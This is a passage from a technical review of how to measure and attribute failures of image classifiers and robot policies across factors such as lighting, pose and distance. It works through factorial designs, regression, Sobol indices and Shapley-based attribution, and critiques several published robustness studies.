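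Some measured gaps are far larger than this. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 69.6 percent of runs when the fit between an object and its container changed, and on 94.2 percent when an object had a new colour. If the two effects were independent, it would succeed on about 66 percent of runs with both changes, but it succeeded on only 12.5 percent. The other four policies succeeded on between 9.2 and 12.9 percent.

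Five different policies scored suspiciously close to one in eight on a test with eight tasks. They may all have succeeded almost every time on one task and failed on the other seven. Two other combinations that included the changed fit gave similar scores, so the combined scenes might have made most of the tasks impossible, or the program that checks for success might have malfunctioned. Success rates for each task would show whether the successes came from a single task.

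People reviewed the altered tasks in six rounds to make sure a robot could still complete them. But the reviewed test set contained 335 versions, about what 42 single changes to each of eight tasks would give, so it probably didn't include the combinations of changes.

OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 17.6 percent of runs when an object blocked the place where the robot should put something down. When the simulator also displaced the robot's joints during the task, success rose to 60.0 percent, close to the 62.9 percent for joint displacement alone. The displacement may have helped the robot avoid the obstacle, or the obstacle may not have appeared properly in the combined runs. An evaluator has to confirm that every intended change took effect before interpreting the score as an interaction.

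### From policies to classifiers

Many of these changes affect the task or the robot as well as the image. The table separates them from the changes that affect only the image.

| Study | Visual changes | Changes that are not purely visual |
|---|---|---|
| Mallak and Maalouf | Day or night; season and weather in part | Rural or urban roads; cars or animals |
| Sawada and Kasahara | Camera, lighting, image quality | Starting pose, errors in carrying out commands, instruction |
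| Fei and colleagues | Background, lighting, camera, noise | Object layout, starting pose, instruction |
| *LIBERO-Pro2.0* | Colours, textures, lighting, occlusion, camera and image faults | Object geometry, obstacles, robot state, timing, commands, instruction |

Sawada and Kasahara always apply all six changes together in their combined condition, so their results can't show how many emergent failures the three visual changes would cause alone. Of these robot results, those for the six pairs of visual changes in LIBERO-Plus are the closest to an experiment on a classifier.

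Even purely visual changes affect a policy differently from a classifier, because a classifier answers once for each picture, while a policy acts repeatedly and its actions determine what it sees next. A car with a 0.1 percent risk of failure at each of 200 steps completes about 82 percent of its drives, but at a risk of 0.5 percent per step it completes only about 37 percent. If two visual changes each add a small risk at every step, their success rates over a whole drive will roughly multiply, so multiplication is a natural starting point for policies. This reasoning doesn't carry over to a single picture.

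The OpenVLA-OFT policy uses a camera on the robot's wrist as well as one that films the whole table. Altered lighting lowered its success rate by 11.3 points, compared with 27.1 for a version without the wrist camera. The smaller drop therefore doesn't mean that the policy's vision network handles badly lit images of the table well.

A successful movement doesn't show that the policy recognised the object. When Fei and colleagues changed the instruction to name a different object on the table, the policies usually carried out the original movement. Such a policy may succeed in front of a new background because it has memorised where to reach. A classifier that names the object correctly may also be relying on a shortcut, but not on a memorised movement.

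The paired method transfers easily to lighting, pose and background. A researcher could render five pictures of each object: one in the canonical setting, one with each change alone and one with all three changes. A classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same answer to the same picture, so random variation in its answers would not blur the comparison. Three more pictures, one for each pair of changes, would complete the full factorial design and show which pairs were responsible for the emergent failures. The decision margins would show whether the changes' separate effects had simply added up to more than the margin, or whether each change had become more harmful in the presence of the others.

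## Dividing failures among several factors

A full factorial design is impractical when many factors vary continuously. Researchers can instead sample scenes that vary in all the factors at once, record the network's response to each, and statistically divide the variation in the responses among the factors.

### Fitting a regression to sampled scenes

Galella and colleagues built MAPS for this kind of analysis. It contains 2,618 digital objects from 560 ImageNet classes and a program that renders them under any setting of nine factors: the camera's distance, elevation, roll and azimuth (its direction around the object), the light's power, elevation and azimuth, and the background's hue and saturation. To check that the objects were recognisable, the team searched for a setting in which a network named each object correctly. They found one for 98.6 percent of the objects with AlexNet and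 for 99.5 percent each with ResNet-50 and a ViT. No network recognised the remaining five objects, most of which were long, such as a bullet train, but the ViT recognised all five once the camera could move closer.

For the main experiment, Galella and colleagues chose 100 classes and rendered each object 5,000 times. They picked the settings by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each factor's range into 5,000 equal slices and places exactly one scene in each slice of each factor. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) cites earlier work in which Latin hypercube samples gave more accurate results than purely random ones.

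The team then fitted a separate regression for every pairing of network and object:

margin = b₀ + b₁ · distance + b₂ · elevation + … + b₉ · saturation

They first standardised the margin and each factor to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A coefficient of −0.5 for distance then means that moving the camera away by one standard deviation lowers the margin by half a standard deviation. Because the factors vary almost independently in the sample, the square of a factor's coefficient is the share of the margin's variance that the factor explains, here 25 percent. The squares add up to R², the share that the whole regression explains.

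Camera distance had the largest average coefficient, and greater distance lowered the margin. Camera roll, background saturation and camera elevation also had considerable effects, while the three lighting factors mattered less. Distance and elevation were among the three strongest factors for all 20 networks. However, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet differed markedly in their sensitivity to background saturation and light power, even though they are about equally accurate.

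A straight line can't represent a factor that does harm at both ends of its range. In Iooss and Lemaître's simulated river, dyke height explained none of the variance in cost in a linear regression, although another method ranked it among the strongest influences. A higher dyke prevents floods but costs more to build, so the two effects probably cancelled in the linear fit. To capture such effects, Galella and colleagues fitted a second model that added the square of each factor and the products of pairs of factors. Camera elevation had a strong squared term, because the margin shrank sharply when the camera was very low or very high.

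Such rankings are more trustworthy when the regression fits well. *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (Newman, Naha and colleagues, 2025) cites a rule of thumb that R² should be at least 0.7 before factors are ranked by their linear coefficients. Galella and colleagues plot R² for each network and class but don't give an average in the text.

They also call distance and elevation the dominant drivers of recognition failure, which is a stronger claim than the regression supports. In the regression, a fall in the margin from 12 to 8 counts as much as a fall from 2 to −2, but only the second turns a correct answer into an error. A regression on the log-odds of a correct answer would measure the factors' effect on failures more directly.

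### Adding up coefficients

The second model makes it harder to give each factor a single weight. Four of the nine factors are angles that span a full circle, and Galella and colleagues enter each of these as a sine and a cosine so that 359 degrees and 1 degree count as neighbours. This gives 13 columns, along with their 13 squares and 78 pairwise products, 74 of which combine two different factors. The weight of a factor is the sum of the absolute coefficients of all terms that contain it. The team splits this weight into a main effect and an interaction part.

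This procedure probably inflates the interaction part. Suppose that distance doesn't interact with anything, the model explains half of the variance, and the columns are uncorrelated. With 4,500 pictures in each fit, chance alone would give each product a coefficient of about 0.008 in absolute size. Distance appears in 12 products, so this would add about 0.10 to its weight. Averaging over many objects wouldn't remove the excess, because absolute values can't cancel. If the team had squared the coefficients instead, the same 12 terms would account for only about 0.1 percent of the variance.

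Many of the columns are strongly correlated. If the software multiplies raw values, the product of distance and light power has a correlation of about 0.66 with distance, since both numbers are always positive. Galella and colleagues handle this with ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and so tends to spread an effect over correlated columns. Part of the effect of distance alone can then end up in its products and count as interaction. This problem can't explain why distance has the largest coefficient, because distance also has the largest coefficient in the first model, which has no products.

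Even without noise or correlation, absolute coefficients and squared ones give interactions different shares. If we code the levels in the four-cell example as +1 (upright, bright) and −1 (tilted, dim), the accuracies follow exactly from

accuracy = 0.675 + 0.175 · pose + 0.075 · light − 0.025 · pose · light

The interaction makes up 9 percent of the sum of the three absolute coefficients, but only 1.7 percent of the sum of their squares. *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (2016) discusses a related problem. If the raw index for one factor is twice that for a pair, it is unclear whether the factor is twice as important. Shares of variance allow that comparison because they are parts of one total. Newman and colleagues, who studied two river models and one crop model, found that adding squared and product terms often improved the fit only slightly and left them with coefficients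 they would have had to combine somehow.

### Dividing the variance

The squared coefficients are a special case of a decomposition that works for any response, including one that no straight line or parabola fits. For two factors, we write accuracy as

Y = m + a(pose) + b(light) + c(pose, light)

Here m is the mean accuracy over all conditions, a is the average accuracy at a given pose minus m, b is the same for light, and c is whatever remains. The four cells break down as follows.

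| Condition | Mean | Pose | Light | Interaction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, bright | 0.675 | +0.175 | +0.075 | −0.025 | 0.90 |
| Upright, dim | 0.675 | +0.175 | −0.075 | +0.025 | 0.80 |
| Tilted, bright | 0.675 | −0.175 | +0.075 | +0.025 | 0.60 |
| Tilted, dim | 0.675 | −0.175 | −0.075 | −0.025 | 0.40 |

The variance of Y is the average of (a + b + c)². Multiplying this out gives a², b² and c², plus the cross-products 2ab, 2ac and 2bc. If pose and light vary independently, the cross-products average to zero. For instance, at a fixed pose a is constant while c averages to zero over the light levels, so ac averages to zero as well. This leaves

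Var(Y) = Var(a) + Var(b) + Var(c)

In the example, the variance due to pose is 0.030625 (83.1 percent of the total), that due to lighting is 0.005625 (15.3 percent) and that due to their interaction is 0.000625 (1.7 percent). On the log-odds scale, where the factors don't interact, pose accounts for 83.0 percent and lighting for 17.0 percent.

These shares are called Sobol indices. Nine factors have 2⁹ − 1 = 511 of them, one for each factor, pair, triple and so on, so researchers usually report only two numbers per factor:

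first-order index = Var(E[Y | this factor]) / Var(Y)

total index = 1 − Var(E[Y | all the other factors]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | …] is the average response when the listed factors are held at given values. The first-order index measures a factor's effect by itself, and the total index adds every interaction involving that factor. In the example, the total indices are 84.7 percent for pose and 16.9 percent for lighting, which add up to more than 100 percent because both include the interaction. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (Da Veiga, 2021) explains that a large gap between a factor's two indices indicates strong interactions, while a factor with a low total index is unimportant and can stay at a default value.

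*Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) interprets the first-order index as the expected reduction in variance when the factor is fixed. The reduction is an average because it depends on the value at which the factor is fixed. For pose, 7 percent of the original variance remains if every object is upright and 27 percent if every object is tilted. The average is 17 percent, so the expected reduction is 83 percent, which is pose's first-order index.

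Iooss and Lemaître estimate that direct sampling takes around 10,000 model runs to compute one factor's index with an uncertainty of 10 percent. A common way to reduce the computation is to fit a faster approximation to the network's responses and compute the indices from that.

### A weld and a car emblem

Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*. Polynomial chaos is a form of regression that builds a polynomial from terms that are uncorrelated under the distribution from which the settings are drawn, so the squared coefficients, suitably scaled, add up to the variance. The share of a factor or interaction is the sum of the scaled squared coefficients of the terms that contain exactly the factors involved.

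The first test used a ResNet18 that sorts photographs of welds into good welds and five kinds of defect. Bahr and colleagues made 1,000 altered copies of one photograph, changing the brightness by a factor between 0 and 2, rotating the picture by up to 30 degrees and tilting it by up to 20 degrees. They measured the log-odds of the network's class probability, and the table breaks down its variance.

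| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Tilt alone | 37.0% |
| Brightness alone | 17.1% |
| Rotation alone | 11.0% |
| Brightness and tilt | 16.2% |
| Rotation and tilt | 9.6% |
| Brightness and rotation | 3.0% |
| All three | 6.1% |

Interactions account for 35 percent of the variance, and most of them involve tilt, which brings tilt's total index to 69 percent. The paper's text lists brightness and rotation as the least influential factors, at 0.03 each. But in its table, 0.03 is the interaction between the two, and brightness alone has nearly six times that share.

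The second test examined a network that BMW uses to check whether its cars carry the right emblem. This time the team turned a real emblem under a real lamp and took 100 photographs, at angles from −180 to 180 degrees and light levels up to 7,000 lux. Rotation alone accounted for 36.8 percent of the variance, brightness alone for 22.9 percent and their interaction for 40.3 percent.

That interaction is less certain than the results for the weld. The approximation's relative error was 0.23, compared with 0.057 for the weld. The polynomial went up to the sixth power in one variable and the fifth in the other. If it included every combination of these powers, it had 30 interaction terms but only 11 terms for the single factors, so random error in the coefficients would mostly have counted as interaction. Using more photographs, or testing the fit on photographs it hadn't used, would show how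 much of the 40 percent is real.

Both tests measure variation in confidence, and much of that variation may be harmless. The log-odds change by 4.6 when the probability of the correct class falls from 99.99 to 99 percent, and by the same amount when it falls from 99 to 50 percent. The weld results also come from a single photograph. Bahr and colleagues say it remains to be tested whether the indices generalise to the rest of the dataset.

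### Variance inside the network

Sobol indices can describe any number that a network computes. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) applies them to regions of a picture to find which ones a decision depends on. A high index for a dog's head shows that the decision depended on the head, but not whether better lighting would have changed it.

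Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, studied the activity of individual units inside AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18. They altered ImageNet pictures in several ways at once. One set of changes included erasing a rectangle, blurring and removing colour, and the other included small rotations and changes in brightness, contrast and hue. They also varied the order of the changes, since blurring before erasing gives a different picture from erasing before blurring, and treated both the order and the object's class as factors. Computing the Sobol indices for AlexNet and ResNet18 required more than two million altered pictures per set.

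In deeper layers, the object's class explained more of the variance and the alterations explained less, as one would hope in an object classifier. Some deep units still responded strongly to simple alterations such as blurring. The order of the alterations had a low first-order index but a high total index, from which Kharyuk and colleagues conclude that order matters through interactions. That conclusion depends on how they chose the photographs, because their factors include the class but not the individual photograph. If the software drew a new photograph from the class each time, differences between photographs would have raised every total index.

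The study also shows why variance in a network's activity doesn't reliably predict its errors. Mirroring the pictures produced structured patterns of sensitivity in the units, yet it lowered AlexNet's accuracy only from 56.3 to 56.2 percent. A unit that responds to dogs facing left will change its activity when the picture is mirrored, but another unit can respond instead, so the network's answer stays the same. Removing the colour or shifting the hue also affected the units, but each lowered AlexNet's accuracy to about 34 percent. Kharyuk and colleagues measured accuracy for one change at a time, so their results don't show how much each change contributes to the errors when changes are combined.

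### Dividing a drop in accuracy

An engineer may care more about explaining a particular loss in accuracy than about variance. In the four-cell example, accuracy falls by 50 points between upright objects in bright light and tilted objects in dim light. Dimming the light alone lowers accuracy by 10 points and tilting the objects alone lowers it by 30, which leaves 10 points of the loss unassigned. If we start from the worst cell instead, correcting the light alone regains 20 points and correcting the pose alone regains 40, which together exceed the loss by 10 points.

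The Shapley value resolves this by averaging over the orders in which the factors could change. It comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint profit among the members of a coalition. For classifiers, let v(S) be the accuracy lost when the factors in the set S change and the rest stay canonical. Then

Shapley value of a factor = average over all orders of [v(factors before it, and the factor itself) − v(factors before it)]

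| Order of changes | Points lost to light | Points lost to pose |
|---|---|---|
| Light first, then pose | 10 | 40 |
| Pose first, then light | 20 | 30 |
| Average | 15 | 35 |

The shares now add up to 50. Nine factors can be changed in 362,880 orders, but these orders involve only 512 different sets of changed factors, so measuring 512 accuracies is enough.

With two factors, the Shapley value for lighting equals its average effect when both poses are equally common, but with three factors the two can differ. An equally weighted average gives each of the four combinations of pose and background a weight of 1/4. The Shapley value gives 1/3 to the combination where neither has changed, 1/3 to the one where both have, and 1/6 to each of the other two.

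The Shapley rule splits the 10-point interaction equally, 5 points to each factor, whatever the classifier does internally. The equal split follows from conditions that Shapley imposed. The shares must add up to the total, factors that always contribute equally must receive equal shares, a factor that never changes anything must receive nothing, and the shares for two separate losses must add up when the losses are combined. These rules are sensible for partners dividing a profit, but we have no reason to prefer them for a classifier. It would be just as consistent to divide the interaction in proportion to the separate effects, which would give totals of 12.5 points for light and 37.5 for pose.

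The same rule can divide other quantities. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) lists cost, reward and variance as possible choices for v. Applied to variance, the rule gives Shapley effects, which in our example are 83.9 percent for pose and 16.1 percent for light. When factors are independent, each factor's Shapley effect lies between its first-order and total indices. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) gives an example with correlated factors where it does not.

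Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use Shapley values to explain why a model does worse in one environment than in another. They reweight existing data, rather than restaging scenes, to estimate how the model would perform if only some aspects of the environment changed. In the earlier example of bright and dim photographs, accuracy was 36 points lower on the dim ones, which also showed more tilted objects. Changing only the light would lower accuracy by 12 points, and changing only the mixture of poses would lower it by 18. The Shapley values are 15 points for light and 21 for poses, the same division as before.

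But this division assumes that light and pose changed for separate reasons. Suppose objects get knocked over because people can't see them in the dark. Then only the light changed independently, and all 36 points should be attributed to it. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the user to supply a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others, and they show that accuracies alone can't determine the right division. Like stratification, their reweighting needs the original data to contain some examples of the new conditions.

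A single set of shares can also hide differences between parts of the data. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares a detector that uses only a camera with one that uses only LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. It identifies the main cause of failure separately for each distance range, because laser returns thin out with distance at a different rate than images lose detail.

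### Variance, a drop in accuracy, and a single error

In the four-cell example, pose accounts for 83 percent of the variance in accuracy but 70 percent of the drop. The shares differ because variance squares the average effects, which are 35 points for pose and 15 for light, and squaring widens the gap between them. A factor that never varies explains none of the variance, but it can still cause errors. In a warehouse that is always dim, for example, better lamps would prevent some errors even though lighting explains none of the variance in accuracy.

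Pose explains 83 percent of the variance in accuracy between the four conditions, which is 0.037. Individual answers, scored as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, have a much larger variance of 0.219. Pose explains only 14 percent of this, and lighting less than 3 percent. Most of the rest comes from differences between the objects, some of which the classifier recognises in every condition and some in none.

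Neither kind of share explains why the classifier misread a particular picture. The classifier misreads 60 of 100 tilted objects in dim light. Suppose that better light or an upright pose never makes an object harder to recognise. The four accuracies are then compatible with both of these cases, among others.

| Why the object is misread | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier misreads it even when upright in bright light | 10 | 10 |
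| Dim light alone is enough, but tilting alone isn't | 10 | 0 |
| Tilting alone is enough, but dim light alone isn't | 30 | 20 |
| Either change alone is enough | 0 | 10 |
| Only both changes together are enough | 10 | 20 |

The Shapley values are 15 and 35 points in both cases, because the rule divides an error equally between light and pose whether either change alone would have caused it or both were necessary. The difference matters when deciding what to fix, because adding a lamp prevents errors that require both changes but not errors that either change would cause alone.

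Better lamps would correct 20 of the 60 errors in either case, so the totals are enough to decide whether to buy the lamps. A researcher who wants to learn why the classifier misclassified one object has to render that object in the other three conditions as well.

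## Why rankings of factors disagree

Ibrahim and colleagues ranked lighting last of five factors, and Galella and colleagues found that it mattered much less than camera distance. In Mallak and Maalouf's driving tests, the change from day to night tied for first. All three teams controlled their factors deliberately, so confounding is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement. But they gave the same names to different variables and varied them over different ranges.

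### One name for several variables

| Study | "Lighting" | "Background" or surroundings | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Colour of a spotlight | 25 photographs of real places | Accuracy |
| Galella and colleagues | Power and direction of one lamp | Hue and saturation | Decision margin |
| Mallak and Maalouf | Day or night | Rural or urban roads | Successful drives |

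A change of background can mean a plain coloured backdrop, a cluttered photograph of a city, or a drive through a city, which also brings different roads. To find out how much of the disagreement comes from these different definitions, researchers would have to test the same networks with several versions of each factor.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) compares how far a driving policy's planned path moves when the camera image is given a night-time look and when a pedestrian is removed. For every policy, removing the pedestrian moved the path only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as the night-time look did.

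Lighting ranks above a pedestrian by this measure, but the measure counts every change in the plan, including sensible ones. Careful drivers slow down in the dark, although the paper assumes that lighting should not change what a driver does. In the night-style images, the DiffusionDrive policy planned to drive 37 percent faster and pass closer to the pedestrian, which is clearly a mistake. DiffusionDriveV2, which also uses LiDAR, planned to drive 8 percent slower and keep more distance. The measure counts this change too, although it may be sensible.

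### Wider ranges and higher ranks

A factor looks more important when researchers vary it more widely. Suppose a classifier's margin falls by 1 for every metre between the camera and the object, and rises by 3 as a lamp goes from its lowest to its highest power. Suppose also that both effects are linear and don't interact, and that the researchers sample both settings evenly. The variance of an evenly spread quantity is its range squared, divided by 12, so each factor's share of the variance depends on the square of the total change it causes.

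| Distances tested | Change in margin from distance | Change in margin from light | Share due to distance | Share due to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 metres | 1 | 3 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 to 4 metres | 3 | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 to 8 metres | 7 | 3 | 84% | 16% |

The classifier is the same in every row. Standardised regression coefficients like those of Galella and colleagues also depend on how much each factor varies, because standardising multiplies a factor's slope by its standard deviation.

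Galella and colleagues varied camera distance from 1 to 8, in units in which every object fits inside a sphere of diameter 1. An object at the farthest setting appears roughly one-eighth as wide as at the nearest and covers about 1/64 of the area. They varied the lamp's power only tenfold, whereas the sun gives about 400,000 times more light than the full moon. A wider range of lamp power might well have moved lighting up the ranking. Comparisons between networks are safer here than comparisons between factors, since all 20 networks were tested on the same ranges. Galella and colleagues present their dataset as a common frame for comparing models and say that it isn't meant to measure robustness in use.

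A factor's ranking depends on how often each of its levels occurs, as well as on their range. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2023) illustrates this with measles. In the example, unexposed people never catch it, while exposed people catch it with a probability of 0.90 without immunity and 0.03 with it. Exposure is the more important variable when almost everyone is unexposed and not immune, because immunity makes no difference to unexposed people. Immunity is more important when almost everyone is exposed and immune.

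Rotation and loss of light have no common unit, so 10 degrees of one can't be equated with a certain amount of the other. An engineer can take the ranges and frequencies of each factor from the place where the system will work, which makes the ranking valid for that place. Researchers who don't know where the system will work can publish the accuracy at each level of each factor, so that readers can calculate the effect over their own range.

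### When one change brings others with it

Some factors can't be changed without changing others. Moving the camera away from an object makes it look smaller and cover fewer pixels, and brings more of the background into view. Turning an object moves its shadows and hides some of its parts. In Leclerc and colleagues' scenes, a new panorama changed the light as well as the background.

Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SynDORBench*, built a test around one of these links. They rendered a single person outdoors as a fixed security camera would show them, and asked models whether a person was visible. They chose the distances with the help of DORI, a standard for surveillance cameras that gives the number of pixels per metre a human observer needs to detect, observe, recognise or identify someone. For a simple camera,

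pixels per metre = (picture height in pixels × focal length) / (sensor height × distance)

Doubling the distance halves the pixel density if the lens and sensor stay the same. The test uses densities of 187.5, 93.8 and 43.8 pixels per metre, which correspond to distances of 5.4, 10.8 and 23 metres. Seen from the side, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 320 pixels high at the shortest distance and 75 at the longest.

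The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 18 models. YOLO11x is a conventional object detector, and the others answer questions about images. None has more than about 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, so these scores don't describe the best current models.

| Model | Day, 5.4 m | Day, 10.8 m | Day, 23 m | Night, 5.4 m | Night, 10.8 m | Night, 23 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
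| YOLO11x | 95.1 | 85.4 | 53.5 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0 | 95.8 | 73.8 | 69.3 | 63.2 | 60.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 100.0 | 99.0 | 79.6 | 72.5 | 70.4 | 62.3 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 76.5 | 78.3 | 81.7 |

Even within this one test, the ranking of distance and darkness depends on the model and the range of distances tested. Compared with a daytime picture at 5.4 metres, YOLO11x loses 42 points when the camera moves to 23 metres and 32 when the picture is taken at night instead, so distance ranks first. For GPT-4o mini, the losses are 25 and 30 points, so darkness ranks first. If the test had stopped at 10.8 metres, YOLO11x would have lost only 10 points to distance, and darkness would have ranked first for all four models.

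Yee and colleagues conclude that pixel density and imaging conditions strongly govern the failures. The daytime losses fit this, but distance and pixel density always changed together, so the results can't separate their effects. The total effect of distance includes every consequence of moving the camera away, while the direct effect is what remains when one consequence, here pixel density, is held fixed.

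To measure the direct effect of distance, an experimenter could lengthen the lens from 2.8 to 11.9 millimetres as the camera moves from 5.4 to 23 metres, so that the person in the picture keeps the same number of pixels. If GPT-4o mini scored 96 percent on those pictures, the direct effect would be 3 points, and the other 22 points of its daytime loss would come from the lost pixels. A buyer deciding where to mount a camera needs the total effect, but someone wondering whether a better lens would solve the problem needs to know how much of the loss comes from lost pixels.

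The longer lens also narrows the view, so less of the background is visible. A sensor with about 4,600 rows of pixels instead of 1,080 would keep both the wide view and the pixel density. But many models shrink a picture before analysing it, which would discard most of the extra pixels. Researchers who report a direct effect should therefore specify how they held the consequence fixed.

The same question applies to the large effect of camera distance that Galella and colleagues found. They attribute it to training photographs, which presumably include few objects at such distances. Distant objects also appear in less detail, which is another possible cause. Two more sets of images could separate the effect of lost detail from that of unfamiliar size. One would crop and enlarge the distant object, which restores its size but not its detail. The other would render the same crop at a higher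 resolution, which restores both.

An experimenter can hold some consequences of turning an object fixed, but not all of them. If a lamp turns with the object, the light keeps falling on the same parts of its surface. But a bicycle seen from the front can't show the same parts as one seen from the side, so the effect of turning it from one view to the other "with the visible parts held fixed" has no meaning.

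### Pictures that nobody could read

Gemma 3n E4B became more accurate at night as the person moved farther away, which seems to contradict everything above. This is probably because of how Yee and colleagues decided which answers were correct. Every picture contains a person, but they counted "no" as the correct answer for the night pictures in which nobody could see the person.

People first judged whether they could make out the person in each of a sample of 2,000 pictures. For each picture and a copy brightened by simulated night-vision processing, software then calculated how much of the image the person filled and how much the person differed from the surroundings in brightness, colour and edges. The team trained a classifier to predict the human judgements from these measurements, then used it to label the remaining night pictures. In cross-validation, which tests the classifier on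 pictures left out of its training, its labels matched the human judgements 90.5 percent of the time.

The scores of a very small model, SmolVLM2-500M, show roughly how many people were not visible. At night and 23 metres, its accuracy of 33.1 percent and its F1 score, averaged over the two answers, match those of a model that always answers "no", so about a third of those pictures must be labelled "not visible". A similar calculation for 5.4 metres gives about 7 percent. A model that misses people in the dark therefore scores higher as the distance grows, because "no" is correct more often.

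The correct answer is always "yes" by day, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 100 percent on the daytime questions. Part of the difference between the day and night scores comes from the change in correct answers.

The labels still help to separate failures to find a visible person from failures to find an invisible one. At 5.4 metres at night, Gemma 3n E4B was wrong on 23.5 percent of pictures. Only about 7 percent of the people were invisible, so unless some labels are wrong, the model missed a visible person in at least 16 percent of the pictures. Missing an invisible person isn't evidence of a weakness in the model, because a "yes" would have been a lucky guess.

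A human baseline can change how factors rank. Suppose that greater distance and dim light each lower a model's accuracy by 25 points, so that they rank equally on the model's accuracy alone. If people lose 20 points to distance and only 2 to dim light, most of the model's loss from distance probably reflects missing information, and the remedy is a better camera. Most of its loss from dim light comes from the model itself, so further training may help.

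Yee and colleagues provide a human score only for a harder question, what the person is doing, based on one non-expert's answers for 300 pictures. The score measures how similar in meaning an answer is to the correct one, and even the weakest models scored 0.75.

| | 5.4 m | 10.8 m | 23 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Best model at that distance | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The human lost 0.11 over this range and the best models only about 0.01. The models probably lost less because they made little use of the fine detail available at 5.4 metres, so its disappearance had little effect on them. Their smaller loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean they are more robust to distance than the person. The human figures are only a rough guide, since they come from one participant and about 100 pictures per distance.

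Human performance isn't an upper limit on what a model can achieve either. Night-vision processing raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy at 5.4 metres from 69.3 to 79.9 percent. The processing uses only the dark picture, so it can't add information about the scene. The dark pictures must therefore have contained evidence that the model failed to use, and a person looking at an unprocessed dark picture may miss the same evidence.

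### Correlated factors

Sobol indices divide variance among factors without overlap only when the factors vary independently. A renderer can ensure this, but factors rarely vary independently in collected photographs. In the earlier example of 2,000 photographs, objects were tilted in 80 percent of the dim pictures and 20 percent of the bright ones, which gives light and pose a correlation of 0.6. Suppose dim light and tilting lower the margin by equal amounts, without interacting, and nothing else affects it.

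The light level alone then predicts 80 percent of the variance in the margin, because a dim photograph probably also shows a tilted object. Pose alone also predicts 80 percent. Each factor adds only 20 percentage points to what the other predicts, so either one can predict the remaining 60 percent.

| Measure | Light | Pose | Sum | Treatment of the shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 80% | 80% | 160% | Counts it twice |
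| Total index | 20% | 20% | 40% | Leaves it out |
| Shapley effect | 50% | 50% | 100% | Splits it equally |

In *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021) describe the same three treatments for measures used in linear regression. They favour Shapley effects, which always add up to 100 percent and are never negative. They also apply the Shapley rule to failures, scoring each outcome as 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise. For a river with a dyke, this shifts the analysis from what changes the water level to what causes floods. For a classifier, failure would mean a margin below zero.

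When factors are correlated, Shapley effects can give credit to a factor that does nothing. If the classifier in the example ignored pose, pose would still predict 36 percent of the variance through its correlation with light, but it would add nothing once the light level was known. Pose would therefore receive the average of 36 and 0, or 18 percent of the credit, although straightening every object would not prevent any errors.

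The ranking can even depend on how many names researchers give to one variable. Suppose distance explains 60 percent of the variance and light 40 percent, with no correlation between them. If researchers add pixel density, which depends only on distance, the Shapley rule gives distance and pixel density 30 percent each. Light now ranks first, although neither the pictures nor the classifier has changed. Reporting one share for the group of linked factors avoids this, but it gives no information about the factors within the group.

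### Impossible combinations and cohort Shapley

The Shapley rule requires the accuracy for every combination of factors, but some combinations never occur, such as a midnight scene with hard shadows from the sun. A renderer might still produce the picture, but the classifier's answer would be poor evidence of how it behaves in real scenes. Mase and colleagues object to explanations that rely on such inputs, which can be very unlike anything in the model's training data. They also cite work showing that an unfair algorithm can be made to look fair by changing only its answers to artificial inputs.

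Their alternative, cohort Shapley, uses only cases that someone has observed. It starts from one target picture and defines

v(S) = average result for all pictures that resemble the target in every factor in S

When S contains no factors, this is the average over the whole collection. Adding factors to S narrows the group, or cohort. The Shapley value of a factor is the average change from adding it, taken over all orders in which the factors can be added. The target always belongs to its own cohort, so no cohort is empty.

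In the collection above, the classifier is right on 66 percent of all 2,000 photographs, 48 percent of the dim ones, 44 percent of those with tilted objects, and 40 percent of the dim ones with tilted objects.

| Order of narrowing | Points due to light | Points due to pose |
|---|---|---|
| Light first, then pose | 18 | 8 |
| Pose first, then light | 4 | 22 |
| Average | 11 | 15 |

The values add up to 26 points, the difference between 66 and 40 percent. If all four combinations of light and pose were equally common, the values for the same classifier would be 8.75 points for light and 18.75 for pose. The value for light is higher in the actual collection because dim photographs often show tilted objects.

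An example from Mase and colleagues shows how the method handles an impossible combination. Their model has three yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 for one combination and 0 for the other seven. The target is a case with output 0. If all eight combinations occur equally often, the method assigns the three inputs −1/12, −1/12 and +1/24. If the combination with output 1 can't occur, the method assigns zero to all three, which is reasonable because the output never varies among the cases that exist.

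The method needs only the model's answers, so researchers can apply it to a commercial system using photographs they already have. But it measures association, so it has the weaknesses of any comparison between collected photographs. When Mase and colleagues removed one combination from the data for another model, an input that the model never used received a value of 0.03. They defend assigning values to unused inputs in studies of fairness, because a model that isn't given a person's race may still use information correlated with it. However, these values are a drawback for an engineer choosing what to repair.

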